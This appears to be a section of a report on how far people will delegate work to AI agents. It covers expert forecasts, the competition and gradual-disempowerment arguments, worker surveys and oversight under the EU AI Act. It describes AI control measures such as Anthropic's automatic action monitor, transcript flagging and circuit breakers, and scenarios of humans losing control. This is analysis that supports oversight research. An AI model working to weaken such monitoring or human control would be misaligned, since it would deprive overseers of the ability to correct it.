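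About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August, too many for people to approve each action. An automatic monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about 21,000 of a billion that month, or one in 47,000, according to Mint. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent about 50 of the most serious to people. People still make the larger decisions, such as which models may run, in which environments, and whether to release them.

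Those larger permissions depend mainly on policy. OpenAI restricted Astra because it might be too capable in one respect, not because it did poor research. Similarly, the absence of AL5 work at Anthropic doesn't by itself show that Claude couldn't do it. AL5 includes deploying a solution without human involvement, so a company that always requires a person to approve deployment would record no AL5 work, however capable its models became.

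## Forecasts of how far delegation will go

A forecast about AI and work may concern what AI will be able to do, how much work people will hand to it, or how much control they will keep. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another. Hinton was largely right that AI would learn to read scans well, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists. OpenAI limited its own researchers' use of Astra because the model might be too capable. Licklider expected computers to end up working alone but gave no testable date. Several recent forecasters have given dates, and some of their forecasts can already be compared with results.

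### What AI will be able to do

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of 339 AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute recruited them. The institute also surveys superforecasters, who have an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and members of the public.

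The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked about METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success and about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the professional.

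| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if it does so before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | – |

The forecasts for the end of 2026 were nearly out of date before the survey closed. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, somewhat below the four hours that Naam gives for the same model. From there, the horizon would pass eight hours in about October 2026 if it doubled every four months, or in about February 2027 if it doubled every seven, so progress would have to slow sharply for the experts' date of 2030 to be right.

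The panel had underestimated AI progress before. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, the median expert forecast a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

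This record is a good reason to expect faster progress on tests than the median expert does. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because the institute's definition covers every desk job, including work whose results are vague or take years to judge. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Combined with the median date of 2050, that implies a roughly 40 per cent chance by 2050.

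Some of the panel's other figures are hard to interpret. In 2025 the average expert gave "rapid" progress by 2030 a 23 per cent chance, and a slow scenario, in which progress stalls near current levels, 28 per cent. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the institute had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario. Someone who expected 30 per cent of panellists to choose the slow scenario would answer 30 whether they were 51 or 99 per cent sure of that forecast.

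The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects much faster progress. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company's agents surpass its best programmers in March 2027. Within the scenario, most of the company's human researchers have nothing useful to contribute a few months later. By early 2026 the group had delayed its estimate for fully automated coding to around the early 2030s. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time of METR's horizon at 4 to 4.5 months, which again suggests earlier dates.

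In the scenario, AI makes the company's progress on training methods 50 per cent faster in early 2026. Anthropic later estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times for its own research. The two figures are close, but Anthropic was assessing its own work and may have measured something different. The scenario's predictions about agents replacing researchers were for 2027, so events in 2026 can't confirm them.

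### How much work people will hand over

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of US work hours generative AI would assist. The forecasts would be judged against a survey associated with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or a similar study. The experts' median forecasts were 4 per cent for 2025, 8 per cent for 2027 and 18 per cent for 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page that reproduces the question. The public's median forecast for 2030 was 10 per cent.

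The forecast for 2025 was too low. AI CERTs, a certification company, gives the survey's figure for August 2025 as 5.7 per cent. But the institute had shown respondents an old estimate of 2 per cent as the recent level, and a later version of the study put that level at about 4.1 per cent. The experts had therefore expected the share to double, but it grew by only about 40 per cent.

The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share rose from 4.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, which is about 28 per cent, or 1.3 percentage points, a year. If it keeps growing by 28 per cent a year, it will reach about 17 per cent in mid-2030, close to the experts' forecast. If it keeps growing by 1.3 points a year, it will reach about 11 per cent, close to the public's. AI CERTs' figure suggests that growth had already slowed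 by 2026, which would favour the public's forecast.

It's also unclear what the experts would have forecast if they had seen the right baseline of 4.1 per cent. Some may have been thinking of a level of 18 per cent, and others of a ninefold rise, which would now mean 37 per cent.

Assisted hours are a poor measure of delegation. An analyst who edits a report with a chatbot all morning might count several assisted hours, but almost none if she spends ten minutes briefing an agent and then works on something else while it writes the report. A shift from chatbots to agents could therefore slow the rise in assisted hours even as people delegate more. Workers also reported that AI saved 2.2 per cent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, or about 21 minutes per assisted hour, but such estimates can be very wrong, as METR's first trial showed.

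*AI Changed Work Forever in 2025* (Brynjolfsson, January 2026) forecasts that by 2050 most people will command workforces of AI agents larger than those of the biggest multinational companies. Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, divides work into asking the right question, carrying out the steps, and evaluating the result. He argues that as AI makes the steps cheap, good questions and sound evaluation become more valuable, and many workers will become "Chief Question Officers".

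A workforce of that size would be very hard to evaluate. The largest companies employ about two million people, and one person would need about 70 eight-hour days to spend one second looking at the work of each of two million agents. That person could check only a sample, or whatever other agents selected, and so would have delegated much of the evaluation too. Anthropic already works this way on its busiest internal platform, where automated systems choose the few transcripts that people read.

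Brynjolfsson's forecast is too distant to check, and he doesn't specify how to count the agents a person commands. He also calls the outcome a choice, not inevitable, because a few companies or governments could instead use the same technology to centralise control.

Other forecasters expect AI to become much more capable without quickly changing the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each of five groups, including economists and employees of AI companies, expected AI's abilities to advance substantially by 2030 but the economy to grow by only 2.5 per cent a year. They also expected a small fall in the share of people in the labour force, which demographic change could explain.

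### How much control people will keep

*The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports the results of a survey that Pew Research Center and Elon University ran between 29 June and 8 August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The two organisations asked technologists, business people, academics, policy specialists and activists whether the designers of AI systems in 2035 would let people easily control most of the decisions that affect their lives and involve technology. Of the 540 people who responded, 56 per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes.

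Those who said no expected that powerful companies and governments would have little reason to give individuals control, and that most people would prefer convenience. They also thought the systems would be too complicated for users to direct. Those who said yes expected that customers would demand control, and that regulation, social norms and design would improve over time.

Anderson and Rainie describe the survey as non-scientific. The organisers invited people they had identified in earlier studies, mostly in the United States, according to Pew Research Center, so the 56 per cent doesn't represent experts in general. People who expect the same future could also answer differently because of the wording. One respondent, in a blog post also titled *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), pointed out that the question could be about whether some technology will let people stay in control or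 whether most technology will. He thought the technology would exist but wasn't sure people would use it.

That distinction matters for agents such as Claude Code. Its users can approve each action, as in a system designed for control, but many turn the approval prompts off. Pew and Elon set no test for deciding who was right, so a researcher in 2035 could reasonably count this as evidence for either answer.

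Elon's 2025 follow-up asked different questions. In it, 49 per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good to people's sense of individual agency by 2035, while 11 per cent expected more good than harm, according to 101.1 FM The Answer's *Elon poll*. On a related question, about 58 per cent of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel thought AI would make Americans better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, while the public was almost evenly divided. People could become better at decisions while making fewer of them or feeling less in control.

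### The argument from competition

Whatever people would prefer, competition may force them to delegate. The argument has three premises:

1. AI's ability keeps rising until it can do most tasks at least as well as people.
2. A person in the loop costs time and money, and this cost becomes a larger part of the total as AI gets faster.
3. Companies and states that remove the person outcompete those that don't.

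If all three hold, people will end up delegating almost everything. Gwern made an early version of this argument in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, responding to a proposal to keep AI safe by using it only as a tool that gives advice while people make the decisions.

Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster programmers can release software when only coding speeds up, also applies to oversight. Gwern points out that if a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, no improvement to the program can make the system more than twice as fast. Suppose an agent takes an hour to do a task and a person takes another hour to approve the result. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast, but if a better agent needs only six minutes, removing the person makes it 11 times as fast. A company might then remove the person even if the AI alone made somewhat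 worse decisions.

Better AI can also make review not worth its cost, even for a company with no competitors. Suppose a review costs €50 and catches half of all errors. If the AI makes an error in one job in 100, the company pays for 200 reviews, or €10,000, to prevent one error. If the AI makes an error in one job in 1,000, preventing one error costs €100,000. The company would then have good reason to drop the reviewer for most office work, but not for decisions where one mistake could cost millions.

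Gwern adds that agents should also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run. An agent can always act like a tool by only giving advice, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool. That holds only if the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act, and an owner may not be able to assume it does.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because these systems need people. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI replaces most workers, people lose income and the power to strike. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to respond to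 its citizens.

On this view, people could lose control without any AI system seizing power. Companies hand over decisions about investment, suppliers and hiring to AI because rivals that do so are faster. They then have less reason to train people to make those decisions, so fewer people can take them back. Citizens could try to use the law to stop this, but companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to influence the law. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that close oversight would help, because AI may work too fast, on too large a scale and in ways too complicated for people to follow.

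The argument has many steps, and it depends on all of them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they commonly assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that companies can interrupt at least some of their own work, though the pauses were short and neither company stopped developing models.

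### The case for lasting human direction

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy over decades, not years. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products people build with them, and the slower changes organisations make to how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation, liability for accidents and the consequences of errors to slow adoption most where mistakes are dangerous.

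They also argue that keeping a person in the loop is only one way to control AI. A company can audit an agent's work, limit its access to what the task requires, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. These controls let people direct machines that work much faster than they do. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicts that most tasks will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He compares this to the industrial revolution, when people moved from doing physical work to operating machines.

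Radiology is one of his examples. He doubts that radiologists have kept their jobs because of some ability that AI lacks, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models but employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did when Hinton made his forecast, according to Prospect.

This view challenges the argument from competition. Cutting oversight doesn't always help a company win, because customers and regulators punish failures. Cruise, a developer of self-driving taxis, lost its permit to run driverless cars in California after an accident in 2023, and its owner later stopped funding the service. Its rival Waymo kept expanding. Agents that usually work but sometimes fail badly may have the same problem. In a paper with others, Narayanan and Kapoor propose measuring agents' reliability separately from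 their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but replies that "the pressure will always be there". Punishing failures also works best when they are as visible as a crash, and a company may never trace a bad investment to an agent's forecast. If agents become more reliable than people, liability may push companies towards delegation, since a court could ask why a hospital let a doctor overrule a better system.

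Slow adoption doesn't show how far delegation will eventually go. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that AI could have a gradual effect and still be unlike earlier technologies. The comparison with the industrial revolution may not hold, because people moved into supervision when steam engines couldn't supervise each other. In Anthropic's test, an automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. If AI is also better at supervising, people may not keep that work.

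Narayanan and Kapoor have since answered their critics in a guide. According to daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that organisations still need time to integrate a tool, even when they can access it instantly. They find it hard to agree with people who share the outlook of *AI 2027* because the two sides make different assumptions about how technology affects society. Surveys of workers support their view of adoption so far. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* suggests that understanding why some workers adopt AI and others don't may be as important as understanding what AI can do.

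The strongest reason to expect people to keep directing AI is that some work depends on their preferences. A better agent may write a better plan for Portugal, but the owners of the bicycle company still have to tell it how much risk they will accept. They may, however, state their wishes once and leave everything else to the agent. They would then keep authority over the goal while doing very little work, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about control better than their prediction about jobs.

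### The premises in three kinds of work

Diagnosis, programming and AI research support the premises to different degrees.

| Premise | Diagnosis | Programming | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability keeps rising | GPT-5 alone beat kidney doctors who used it, on cases people had prepared | AI slowed METR's developers in early 2025 but probably sped them up by 2026 | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's work by August 2026, but reviewers rejected both papers agents wrote alone |
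| A person in the loop costs time | Swedish screening cut reading work by 44% by using one radiologist for most scans | Each reviewer at one company had about twice as many pull requests | Anthropic ran too many agents for people to approve each action |
| Competition removes the person | US public insurers pay only if a licensed doctor does the final reading | The same company let human review fall from 89% to 68% of pull requests | OpenAI and Anthropic restricted some agents despite competing with each other |

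The premise about competition has the least support. The software company was pursuing a target set by its own chief technology officer, and the study didn't compare it with a rival that had kept its reviewers. No one has shown that a company lost business because it supervised its agents too closely. The first two premises have more support, but they explain only why a company might want less human involvement and don't show that keeping more would hurt its business.

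### What workers want to keep

Workers' wishes could also limit delegation. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 to build a database called WORKBank. The workers rated 844 computer-based tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI experts rated what agents could do at the time.

Respondents considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether automating it might threaten their job, then rated on a five-point scale how much they wanted AI to do it for them. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1 per cent of tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69 per cent of favourable responses, was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automating only 17.1 per cent of tasks.

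Shao and colleagues also asked how much human involvement each task needed, using what they call the Human Agency Scale.

| Level | The person's part in the task |
|---|---|
| H1 | None |
| H2 | A little input, for the best results |
| H3 | An equal partnership that does better than either alone |
| H4 | Input without which the agent can't finish |
| H5 | Continuous involvement |

In 47 of the 104 occupations, H3 was the level workers most often wanted. H3 includes synergy by definition, but the survey described it to workers as "moderate collaboration", which people may choose because it is the middle option. The result therefore doesn't show that workers had found synergy. Editing was the only occupation in which workers mainly wanted H5.

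Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary in 47.5 per cent of tasks, and the two groups agreed on 26.9 per cent. In the remaining quarter, workers were willing to give up more control than the experts thought wise. Workers may know about parts of a job that the experts overlook, or they may be protecting their jobs, so the disagreement doesn't show who is right.

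The experts' ratings also have problems. The experts agreed only moderately, and they rated computer programming as mainly H1, meaning an agent could do it entirely by itself. In the same months, AI slowed down the experienced developers in METR's first trial. If the experts overrated agents in the field they knew best, they may have overrated them in other fields too.

Workers' wishes seem to have had little influence on what companies build. Shao and colleagues used a language model to match start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator with the tasks in the survey. About 41 per cent of the matches were with tasks that workers did not particularly want automated, and the number of start-ups per task did not differ significantly between tasks workers wanted automated and tasks they did not. An employee who uses an agent voluntarily can keep the tasks she enjoys, but once her employer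 decides how the work is done, her preference matters only if she can bargain over it or quit.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

A law can be a more direct way to keep people involved, because it applies to every competitor in the market. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those used for recruitment, credit scoring, and some decisions in education and policing, as well as many in regulated products such as medical devices.

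The people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions and stop it safely. The law also requires the system to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting.

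Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so supervision can be enough. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's stated reason was that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. Kulveit and colleagues might see the delay as an example of economic pressure weakening regulation.

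If all suppliers must provide for oversight, none gains an advantage in the European market by leaving it out. This weakens the argument from competition but does not disprove it, because companies elsewhere can still work faster and European companies can press for looser rules.

The duty may also keep a person in place without making her oversight effective. She can have the authority to stop a system and still fail to stop it when she should, as most of Anthropic's testers did. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues had full authority to ignore the AI, yet its advice made many of their readings worse. A hospital that wants useful oversight would have to test whether its reviewers catch errors, and change their role if they don't.

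Much of the work people are trying to delegate to agents falls outside Article 14, because an agent that writes ordinary software or estimates demand for electric bicycles is not normally a high-risk system. The duty of oversight would not apply if the bicycle company let its agent send the report on Portugal to the sales department without human review.
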